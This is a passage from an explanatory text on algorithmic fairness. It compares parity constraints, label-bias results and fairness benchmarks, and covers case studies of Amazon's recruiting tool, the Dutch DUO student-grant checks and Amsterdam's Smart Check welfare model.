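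Suppose a classifier is trained on 100 men and 100 women, with demographic parity as the constraint and a penalty of 0.1 for each unit of the gap in acceptance rates. Accepting one more man widens the gap by 0.01, which adds 0.001 to the penalty. One wrong prediction among the 200 people adds 0.005 to the error rate. Accepting a man therefore adds a penalty equal to a fifth of a mistake, and accepting a woman reduces the penalty by the same amount. Without the penalty, the classifier would accept anyone with a better than 50% chance of a positive label. With it, the threshold is 60% for men and 40% for women. If sex is not one of its inputs, the classifier has to approximate these thresholds through other features.

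Agarwal and colleagues' method trains a classifier with a penalty for unfairness, measures the remaining gap between groups, adjusts the penalty and trains again. Reweighing sets its weights once, from the labels alone, and cannot adjust them based on the classifier's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues proved guarantees for accuracy and fairness, but only for one definition of fairness at a time, and they left open how to proceed if the training data lacks the protected attribute.

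### The case against parity constraints

Some researchers objected to all these constraints. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that it is often better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. In practice this means using one cut-off for everybody, even if acceptance and error rates then differ between groups. They warned that requiring equal error rates, or forbidding the use of protected attributes, can harm the groups such rules are meant to protect.

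Error rates are a poor test of whether a court applies the same standard to everyone, because they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. Suppose a court detains anyone with more than a 50% risk of reoffending, and its risk estimates are exact. In one group of 1,000 people, half have an 80% risk and half have a 20% risk. In another group of 1,000, half have a 60% risk and half have a 20% risk. The court detains 100 of the 500 people in the first group who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%, and 200 of the 600 in the second, a rate of 33%. The second group has the higher rate, even though fewer of its members reoffend, because the people the court detains from that group are closer to the cut-off.

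The court could equalise the rates by detaining another 83 people from the first group who have only a 20% risk. That would satisfy the constraint, but it would make the first group worse off without helping the second. A lender could likewise reach demographic parity by lending to minority applicants who will probably default, and the defaults would damage their credit records.

ProPublica's figures illustrate the harm from ignoring a protected attribute. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as high risk, 61.2% of the men but only 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. A court that read the score the same way for both sexes would therefore have been too harsh on women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

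Corbett-Davies and Goel did not think calibration was enough either, since a lender can be calibrated and still redline. Suppose that half the applicants from a minority neighbourhood have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance. A bank that ignores their incomes and gives them all a score of 70% is calibrated, because 70% of them would repay. If its cut-off is 80%, it will refuse them all, including those with a 90% chance, whom it would have accepted if it had used accurate estimates. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell that the bank has ignored useful information.

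The main objection to relying on risk estimates is that they inherit label bias. COMPAS's outcome was a new arrest rather than a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended without being arrested. If the police catch reoffenders from one group more often, an accurate prediction of arrests will exaggerate that group's risk of reoffending relative to other groups.

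For example, suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and that the police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other, so the recorded rates are 30% and 20%. A model that predicts the records perfectly will rate the first group as 1.5 times as likely to reoffend, and it will pass every test of calibration. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that analysts must choose and measure the target carefully, but in criminal justice there may be no better measure.

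Equalised odds relies on the same arrest records, so errors in them distort it too. In this example it would count 100 uncaught reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second as innocent. Hardt and colleagues gave a similar warning about unreliable targets. Demographic parity does not use the recorded outcomes, so errors in them cannot distort it. Here it would require the court to detain equal shares of both groups, whose true rates of reoffending are equal. If the recorded difference were real, the same requirement would make the court detain safer people from one group or release more dangerous people from the other. The court cannot tell from the arrest records alone whether the difference is real.

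## 2018–2026: what the repairs cost and how well they work

By 2018 researchers had many ways to make a classifier meet a parity constraint, and papers usually reported that doing so lowered accuracy. How much it falls depends partly on whether the classifier may use the protected attribute when it makes a decision. It also depends on whether the test labels are fair, because if they record prejudiced decisions, a classifier's corrections to those decisions count as errors.

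### Using the protected attribute only in training

Several methods, including the one by Zafar and colleagues, use the protected attribute to train a classifier but not when the classifier makes decisions. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call these methods disparate learning processes. They argue that such a classifier still treats the groups differently, but less accurately, because it has to infer people's group from other features.

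Their main example uses 2,000 invented job applicants. The employer had hired based only on work experience, and an applicant with about ten years of it had an even chance of being hired. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. An ordinary classifier trained on these records was 96% accurate and selected women at 26% of the rate for men.

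Zafar and colleagues' method raised that ratio to 105% but lowered accuracy to 74%. Because the classifier's inputs excluded sex, it scored applicants higher for having long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, although the old process would have hired someone with 12 years about 99% of the time. It also hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have qualified them.

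Separate cut-offs for men and women would avoid this. If the employer required 7 years from women and 13 from men, it would hire nearly 40% of each sex, and the women it hired would be the most experienced. Based on the formulas that generated the data, accuracy would be about 80%. So most of the 22-point loss comes from requiring equal hiring rates when experience explains the gap, and about 6 points come from hiding applicants' sex.

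Lipton and colleagues proved that separate cut-offs for women and men are never less accurate than a classifier that cannot see sex, when both methods accept the same number of women and the same number of men. Suppose the classifier accepts 40 women and 40 men. An employer who can see sex could instead accept the 40 women and 40 men most likely to have a positive label. The two selections are equally accurate only if they contain the same people. The proof assumes that the employer knows everyone's true chances, which in practice it has to estimate.

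At the other extreme, the remaining features may reveal the group completely, so that z = g(x), where z is the group and x the other features. Any rule f(x, z) can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without formally using z. Lipton and colleagues think the second rule should be as legally suspect as the first. They also point out that developers would have a perverse incentive to add features that predict sex but have nothing to do with the job, because doing so could improve the results of a training-only method.

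They next used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers introduced discrimination by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. The other features revealed little about sex, but Zafar and colleagues' method still used that little information. It rejected 43 students whom an ordinary classifier would have admitted, including five women whose other features resembled the men's.

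In the same test, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's with the ordinary classifier and at most 77.6% with the training-only method. Separate cut-offs raised this ratio to 78.3% with the same accuracy as the training-only method, and to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The percentages below are the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's, with accuracy in brackets. The last column shows the ratio for separate cut-offs at the same accuracy as the training-only method.

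| Dataset and protected attribute | Ordinary classifier | Attribute used only in training | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 31% (85%) | 29% (85%) | 53% |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 82% (89%) | 102% (89%) | 100% |
| Credit card default, sex | 88% (82%) | 85% (74%) | 100% |
| Employees leaving, marital status | 65% (87%) | 69% (86%) | 100% |
| Customers leaving, marital status | 49% (80%) | 84% (79%) | 100% |

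In the census and credit card data, the training-only method made the ratio slightly worse. Lipton and colleagues attribute the credit card result to an approximation the method uses, so the table may understate how well training-only methods work in general, but the proof applies to all of them.

There are reasons to keep the attribute out of decisions. US employment law forbids decisions based explicitly on sex or race, and separate cut-offs are hard to describe as anything else. Lipton and colleagues accept that a training-only method fits the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci* better, because it resembles designing a fairer test before anyone takes it. They say the legality of using the attribute to help a disadvantaged group is debated. There is also a moral argument, since a man with 12 years of experience who is rejected because men need 13 can fairly say that he would have got the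 job as a woman. Helping one group may also harm another that itself faces discrimination, and Lipton and colleagues mention Asian applicants to American universities.

The hair example weakens the moral argument but does not refute it. A rule that rewards long hair passes the twin test, since a man and a woman with the same experience and the same hair get the same decision. But the short-haired woman with 12 years of experience has at least as good a complaint as the man, and she will find it harder to learn why she was rejected. The problem also depends on the developer's aim. Žliobaitė and Custers propose including ethnicity in training and then dropping it. This does not reward proxies, because they aim to value education correctly rather than to equalise the groups' results.

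*Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) uses the mathematics of dividing a cake to study classifiers that meet a fairness constraint by selecting weak candidates from a minority ahead of stronger ones. People had generally assumed that this took malice, as in Dwork and colleagues' example of a firm that interviews unqualified minority candidates. Favier and Calders argue that it can result from the optimisation itself. Lipton and colleagues proved that it cannot happen with the most accurate classifier that meets demographic parity using a separate cut-off for each group, so the danger depends on the constraint and on what information the classifier may use.

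### When the test labels are biased

The comparisons above, like Kamiran and Calders' formula for the accuracy lost by removing discrimination, count a prediction as correct if it matches the recorded label. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) showed that if the records are biased in certain ways, a fairness constraint can make a classifier's predictions match the true labels more often.

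A hypothetical employer has 800 majority and 200 minority applicants. Half of each group have strong applications. Of the strong applicants, 80% would do the job well, and of the weak ones, 20% would. The best rule, hiring all the strong applicants and no others, is right 80% of the time. But a prejudiced manager has recorded half of the minority's good workers as poor.

| | Recorded as good | Recorded as poor |
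|---|---|---|
| Majority, strong application | 320 | 80 |
| Majority, weak application | 80 | 320 |
| Minority, strong application | 40 | 60 |
| Minority, weak application | 10 | 90 |

A learning algorithm that can treat the groups separately will reject everyone in the minority, because doing so disagrees with 50 of the minority's labels, while hiring those with strong applications would disagree with 70.

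If the algorithm must also satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels, it chooses the best rule. That rule accepts 80% of the workers recorded as good in each group, 320 of 400 in the majority and 40 of 50 in the minority. The rates are equal because the manager's mistakes were unrelated to the strength of the application. Rejecting the whole minority would now mean rejecting the whole majority as well, which would disagree with the records 450 times, compared with 230 for the best rule.

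The constraint lowers accuracy from 79% to 77% when measured against the records, but raises it from 74% to 80% when measured against how well people would really do the job. An analyst who had only the records would wrongly conclude that the constraint had made the predictions worse.

Blum and Stangl's general model also allows for people missing from the records. Let r be the minority's share of the population and η the share of people about whom the best rule is wrong. Let β₊ and β₋ be the chances that a good and a poor minority worker appear in the records, and ν the chance that a good one who does appear has the wrong label. With unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

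(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first condition makes the best rule fit the records better than rejecting everybody, and the second makes it fit better than accepting everybody. In the example, the two sums are 0.44 and 0.64. Both conditions hold for any amount of bias if the minority is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time. A large, correctly labelled majority keeps the algorithm from rejecting or accepting everybody.

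The result depends on strong assumptions. The best rule must accept the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in each. If only a quarter of the minority had strong applications, the best rule would accept 57% of the minority's good workers and 80% of the majority's, so it would violate the constraint. The bias must also be unrelated to people's features, and the classifier must be able to use group membership or infer it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and classifiers, but still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair already.

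Other constraints can fail where equal opportunity succeeds. Under the best rule, the employer hires 20% of the majority's recorded poor workers but 40% of the minority's (60 of 150), because some of those 60 are mislabelled good workers. Equalised odds requires these rates to be equal, so it rules out the best rule. Wrong labels do not change anyone's application, so the best rule still hires half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity is also inadequate here, but this seems to be a mistake when mislabelling is the only bias.

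Demographic parity fails if people are missing from the records. Suppose the labels are right, but half of the minority's good workers were never recorded. That leaves 60 strong and 90 weak minority applicants in the data. The best rule accepts 40% of them and 50% of the majority, so a correct rule looks biased. To close the gap without changing the majority's rate, the employer would have to hire 15 of the 90 weak applicants. If it then applied that policy to all 200 minority applicants, including those missing from the records, it would hire about 58% of the minority and 50% of the majority.

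In Blum and Stangl's model, reweighing can handle missing records or wrong labels alone, but it can miss a combination of the two. Suppose 100 of 400 minority workers are good, and their applications distinguish them perfectly from the rest. The records omit 200 of the 300 poor workers and mislabel 50 of the good ones as poor. That leaves 50 workers recorded as good and 150 as poor, so the share recorded as good is still one in four. If the majority's share is also one in four, reweighing changes nothing, even though half of the good minority workers are mislabeled.

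### Matching the repair to the bias

In 2019 Michael Wick and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. They generated fair records, added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, trained classifiers on the result and tested them on unbiased records. In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders and colleagues describe the results and explain them mathematically. On the unbiased test data, fairness and accuracy rose together. But under selection bias, the methods that enforced demographic parity on the biased records overcorrected, as in the example of the missing workers. The exception was a method that measured the gap on a separate, unbiased, unlabeled sample.

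Favier and colleagues proved that this overshooting is a general effect. They assume a fair world in which both groups have the same rate of positive labels, and a biased process that produces the records. If the process leaves out successful members of one group more often than unsuccessful ones, and does not do the same to the other group, even a perfect model of the fair world will show a gap between the groups when tested on the records. The exception is when the features carry no information about the label. Otherwise, a method that forces the gap to zero rules out the perfect model.

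Under their framework, deleting the protected attribute is enough if people with the same features would have had the same chances in the fair world, whatever their group, because the attribute then adds only the bias. This is a strong condition, since it requires treating any difference in the features themselves as legitimate.

An analyst can sometimes tell from the records which kind of bias is possible. If a manager mislabelled half of a group's good workers at random, no combination of features could predict a "good" label with more than 50% certainty. If some members of the group are almost certain to be labelled "good", that much random mislabelling cannot have happened. Favier and colleagues admit that such tests need much better estimates of probability than real data usually allows. In their experiments, reweighing also did worse against selection bias than they expected from their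 theory, and they suspected that the type of classifier was responsible.

Another weakness of artificial data is that its bias does not come from real people's prejudice. To capture such prejudice, Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, took a public file of students' study habits and exam results and asked people to predict the students' grades from limited information. The predictions were biased against boys. Because each student has both a predicted grade and an actual one, researchers can train a classifier on the predictions and test it on the exam results. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, the full paper from 2023, argues that simulations are unlikely to capture the complexity of real decisions. Testing against exam results assumes that the exam was fair, which may not be true in a school with biased teachers or unequal resources.

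Such data remains scarce. *ABCFair*, by Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, used the students' two labels in a benchmark, alongside large census datasets with only one label per person. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) report in *No evaluation without fair representation* that, in both this benchmark and the 2023 paper, some repairs that look good against biased labels do less well against fair ones.

Legast and colleagues have tested most thoroughly so far which repair suits which bias. They took records of students in a Portuguese course and two online courses, where men and women had nearly equal results, and treated these records as unbiased. They then added bias at up to ten levels of intensity, applied eight repairs and tested the classifiers on the original records. One of the repairs, reject option classification, sets a model's least certain predictions to the favourable outcome for the disadvantaged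 group and the unfavourable outcome for the other group.

| Bias added to the training data | Repairs that worked well | Repairs that backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Lower marks for the disadvantaged group | reject option aimed at equal rates | calibrated equalised odds, in some cases |
| Successes missing from one group and failures from the other | reweighing; deleting the attribute | massaging; reject option aimed at equal rates |
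| Weaker members of the disadvantaged group missing | reweighing; deleting the attribute | massaging; all versions of reject option |

The last row shows the danger of assuming which group the bias favours. If weaker female candidates do not apply for a job, the women in the records will look stronger than women in general. Massaging and reject option classification can only change decisions in women's favour, so they enlarge an error that already favours women.

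When Legast and colleagues tested on the fair records, they found no general conflict between fairness and accuracy, since several repairs improved both. When they tested against the biased labels, the best repair for label bias looked like one of the worst. Methods based on equalised odds, which rely on those labels, kept some of the bias.

These results depend on the assumption that the groups would do equally well in a fair world. That assumption helps to explain why deleting the attribute worked here after failing in many earlier tests. Legast and colleagues expect it to work less well when the proxies are stronger. Someone who believes that a recorded gap reflects real differences will think the same repairs introduce error, and no test on these data can settle that disagreement.

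### The Adult census file

Most comparisons of repairs have used recorded labels, very often those in Adult, the census file that Kamiran and Calders used. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted it from US census data and donated it to a public repository in 1996. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, it was meant for testing machine learning in general.

The file's $50,000 threshold strongly affects the results. Only about 11% of the women earned more than that, so a classifier can be right about 89% of them by predicting a low income for every woman. A lower threshold would have produced a different gap between women and men, and a different loss of accuracy from closing it. The label also does not correspond to any decision an organisation had made or needed to make, so it is unclear what predicting it fairly would achieve.

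In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding and colleagues examined the Adult file's origin and limitations and proposed replacements. Their software, folktables, builds prediction tasks from recent US census surveys, covering income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house. The new income task has about 1.6 million records for 2018, compared with 49,000 in Adult, and researchers can create other tasks from the same surveys. The data is newer and larger, but its labels still record how people live in an unequal society, and folktables has no second set of labels to show what would have happened without discrimination.

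### Comparing the methods

In 2019 Sorelle Friedler and colleagues published *A comparative study of fairness enhancing interventions in machine learning*, an open benchmark that ran a range of repairs on several existing datasets. They found that many fairness measures rose and fell together, despite the theorems on their incompatibility. Results also changed with how they divided the data into training and test sets. Because the repair that performs best can differ from one random division to another, a paper that reports only one division is weak evidence.

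A larger comparison, *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020), covered 28 combinations of classifier and repair on three real and four synthetic datasets. It found that some repairs reduced unfairness without materially reducing predictive power, but results varied with the characteristics of the dataset.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, suspected that unfair comparisons had made many newer methods look better than they were. Researchers often compared a new method with equalised odds post-processing, but required exact equality only of the latter. They also built the two on different underlying models, so the effect of a better model could be mistaken for the effect of a better repair.

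To remove the second problem, Cruz and Hardt reversed the repair. Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 points in error rates between groups, and model B, trained under a fairness constraint, is 80% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt's "unprocessing" means keeping B's scores but choosing the cut-offs for each group that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If B then reaches only 81%, A has the better scores. Choosing A's cut-offs to leave a gap of 5 points should give at least B's original 80% accuracy.

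They tested this on the five folktables tasks and a survey of medical spending. They trained 11,000 models in all, including 1,000 on each folktables task (50 versions of each of 20 combinations of classifier and repair). They measured the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two racial groups. In every case, the most accurate model after unprocessing, with its cut-offs adjusted, matched or beat everything else at every level of fairness.

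The other repairs had some value. On three of the five folktables tasks, a pre-processing or in-processing method had produced the model with the best scores. Agarwal and colleagues' method was among the better competitors, though it took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. The difficulty of the task depended heavily on the number of groups. On the income data, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points among four racial groups but 16 between black and white people alone.

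Hardt was one of the inventors of the winning method, but the scale of the experiment and the published code make the result hard to dismiss. The paper is narrower than its title suggests, since it covers only equal error rates on tabular data and treats the recorded labels as correct. The winning method also needs each person's race when making a decision, which many organisations cannot or will not use.

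The newest benchmarks mostly support post-processing, with some warnings. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested repairs on artificial records generated under a privacy guarantee that limits what they reveal about any real person. Post-processing did better than pre-processing in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons and better than in-processing in 79.2%. The average margins were only 0.020 and 0.029 on the study's measure of the trade-off. Post-processing kept its advantage when the researchers calibrated it on privacy-protected data instead of real records.

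In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used program for choosing cut-offs to eight tasks, from criminal justice to farm loans. The program narrowed the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been more than 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5 points. Four cases are too few for a firm rule, but the pattern makes sense because errors in estimating the cut-offs can easily exceed a small gap.

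All five failures among the large gaps turned into improvements when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data that the model had not trained on. An organisation that skips these precautions could blame the method for a measurement problem. Narla also found that identical runs gave different results, because the program makes some decisions at random and its random number generator had no fixed starting point. Setting a fixed starting point makes an audit repeatable, but chance still determines the result for the affected applicants.

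Post-processing did much worse in Legast and colleagues' tests, where a version of equalised odds often failed to improve fairness or lowered accuracy when it did. One reason is that their software used only yes-or-no predictions, while Cruz and Hardt used full scores. The other is the choice of labels, because a method that equalises error rates on biased records can score best in every comparison that uses those records and still preserve the bias. Cruz and Hardt's result is a better guide than Legast and colleagues' if an organisation trusts its labels, but a worse one if it doesn't.

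Large language models have not replaced the older methods on this kind of data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight conventional repairs with eight that put a few carefully chosen examples into a language model's prompt, using Adult, the COMPAS data and a file of 30,000 credit card customers (*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*). The conventional methods were 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures and 11% more accurate. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was outdated by then, but stronger models did not change the result. Training the model on all the data helped, but did not make it significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

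Li and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had been more favourable to language models. Those studies used samples with equal numbers of positive and negative labels in each group, which real applicant pools do not have. This balancing improved the fairness results by 36% to 138%.

A smaller gap can also hide losses to one group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined eight repairs group by group and found that gains for one group came with losses for another. Some of these losses are unavoidable when a bank has a fixed number of loans. But a repair can also close a gap mainly by making decisions worse for the favoured group, and a discrimination score of zero doesn't show which happened.

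## 2018–2026: lending, hiring and welfare systems in use, and the law

Researchers who test a repair on a public dataset can see every feature and label. Outsiders usually know far less about a system in use, and what they know may come from anonymous employees, a lawsuit, a settlement or a full audit. The best-documented cases are from the Netherlands, where two public bodies gave auditors or journalists access to their results.

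### Amazon's recruiting tool

From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that read job applicants' CVs and gave each applicant one to five stars. Nearly everything publicly known about the project comes from Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which cites five people familiar with the project.

The team trained the programs on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 it was clear that the programs were not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally by sex, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). Words in the CVs acted as proxies for sex. According to the Reuters report, as quoted by the blog Super Punch (2018), the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of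 two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

The penalty that Amazon's program gave the word "women's" makes sense if the company had hired a smaller share of the women who applied than of the men, or if the program favoured CVs that resembled those of past recruits. A shortage of women in the data would not be enough to cause it. If Amazon had hired equal shares of male and female applicants, a program that predicted hiring would have had no basis for marking the word down.

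Amazon edited the programs to treat these particular terms as neutral, which is much like deleting the sex column from a table. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company gave up on the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure the programs would not find other ways to discriminate. The version of the Reuters story in Arab News (2018) also attributes the decision to the tool's almost random results, which would have been reason enough to abandon it even if it had treated men and women alike.

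The case illustrates well how proxies work in text, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they did. It rests on anonymous accounts rather than a legal finding, and those accounts don't include the average scores needed to measure the gap between men and women.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch Education Executive Agency, known as DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it while still living at home, so DUO sends inspectors to check. From 2012 to 2023 it chose whom to visit with the help of a points system, which Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe in detail. The system used three features:

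- type of education, with more points for vocational courses than for university
- age, with more points for younger students
- distance from the parents' home, with more points for living nearby

Scores ran from 0 to 180, and 60 or more counted as high risk. Officials wrote these rules by hand, so no algorithm had learned them from biased records. DUO staff then picked students from the list for a home visit. A student who failed the check had to repay the money and could also be fined.

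None of the three features is ethnicity, and DUO held no data on it. After journalists reported in 2023 that the students in trouble were mostly from migrant families, the national statistics office worked out the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients and released group totals. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, used these totals to compare students of Dutch origin with students with a non-European migration background, meaning those born outside Europe or with a parent who was. The figures are for 2014.

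| What happened to the student | Rate for students with a non-European background, as a multiple of the rate for students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Rated high risk by the points system | 2.0 |
| Selected by staff for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Received a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

The points system doubled the risk of a high rating for students with a non-European background, mainly because they were more likely to take the lowest vocational courses and to live near their parents. Age worked partly in the other direction, because the system gave more points to younger students, while Holstege and colleagues found that students over 22 were the most likely to have such a background.

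The staff added more bias than the points did, so an audit of the software alone would have missed most of the disparity. Among students whom the system had rated as high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and pointed to the work instructions as a possible cause. These exempted student houses from visits, for example, and told staff to consider how far students lived from their parents. Distance from parents was therefore a proxy that counted against a student twice, in the points and in the selection by staff.

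If the last two figures in the table are both shares of all grant recipients, then visits to students with a non-European background failed to find misuse only about half as often as visits to other students (3.0 / 6.2 = 0.48). This does not prove that DUO chose the right students to visit, because the count of misuse depends on the inspectors' own judgements, which the audit could not examine, and DUO could have found misuse among Dutch-origin students only by visiting them. Algorithm Audit concluded that the random samples were too small to show which group misused the grant more.

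Under European law, a neutral-looking rule may burden one group more if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. DUO's aim was legitimate, but its rule failed on the means, as the Dutch education minister explained in a November 2024 letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. In random samples from 2014 and 2017, age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education.

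The Dutch government accepted in March 2024 that DUO's checks had involved indirect discrimination, and apologised. In October 2024 a district court annulled DUO's decision against one student, ruling that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because of the discrimination. In November the minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment from 2012 to June 2023, for about 10,000 students. The minister acknowledged that some of them had cheated, but DUO had no lawful evidence against them either. The same month, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had also broken privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

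In *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a further letter from the Dutch Ministry of Education, the government accepted liability for damages. It will offer €2,000 plus interest to students who had to pay and €500 to about 12,000 who only had a visit. It expects to spend €80 million on this, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. DUO now picks students for visits at random.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

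Amsterdam knew about such scandals when it began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to send fewer people to the investigators and be right more often. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing the records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent them the totals.

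The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which they recognised as a proxy. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and had it flag anyone who scored above 0.56.

The city then ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine the people it flagged, who faced no consequences. The journalists calculated four measures for this first version of the model.

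| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one against Dutch applicants. ProPublica and Northpointe's dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict between measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

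That choice has a weakness. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% of the Dutch ones did need investigating, so a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applicants were innocent. If the city had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of a wrong flag, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

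By the city's measure, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before adopting a model, and found that the caseworkers' mistakes disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data using a method similar to Kamiran and Calders' reweighing. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other two combinations. On the test applications, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. It did not help men, and it made the model worse for full-time parents, whose false positive rate had already been higher than other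 people's.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July.) The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was barely better at picking the right ones. The city stopped the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

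Nobody has established why the bias reversed. One likely reason is that the training data did not resemble the applicants. More than half the people in that data had needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Weights that balance the groups among people already under suspicion can overcorrect among ordinary applicants. The city also admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement, so the model may have learned the habits of particular investigators.

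Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. A model that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The journalists compared eight pairs of groups, so a gap this large in at least one pair would not be surprising. The result is better evidence that the correction was unreliable than that the final model was biased against women.

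The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues rule out perfect equality on all the measures here at once, but a bad model can often improve on several together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it describes it as a mathematical certainty that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

Critics of the project raised objections that better bias correction could not have resolved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that balancing the model by nationality could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes. A council that represents welfare recipients thought it disproportionate to screen everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. But Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that cancelling it was also a decision, because it returned applicants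 to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

### Permission to measure

All these tests needed data on protected attributes, and European privacy law restricts much of it. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an organisation can check for sex discrimination fairly easily, but it may be unable to check for discrimination by ethnicity or disability. Amsterdam's tests relied on nationality, so people from ethnic minorities whose only nationality was Dutch counted as Dutch.

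Some auditors have tried to measure bias without data on individuals' migration background. According to a Tweede Kamer record of parliamentary answers, the accountancy firm PwC, the first outside investigator of DUO, instead used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. This method uses one proxy to look for the effects of others, and it tends to understate the disparity because many people in neighbourhoods with a high share do not have a migration background themselves. When the statistics office later supplied actual figures, the minister concluded that the bias appeared to be stronger than PwC's work had suggested.

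Holstege and colleagues tried a method that uses no information about ethnicity. Their program divides students into clusters with similar features, repeatedly splitting the cluster in which the outcome varies most. It then tests whether the clusters really differ on held-out records, with a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. It found three clusters among the 2014 students.

| Share of all students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
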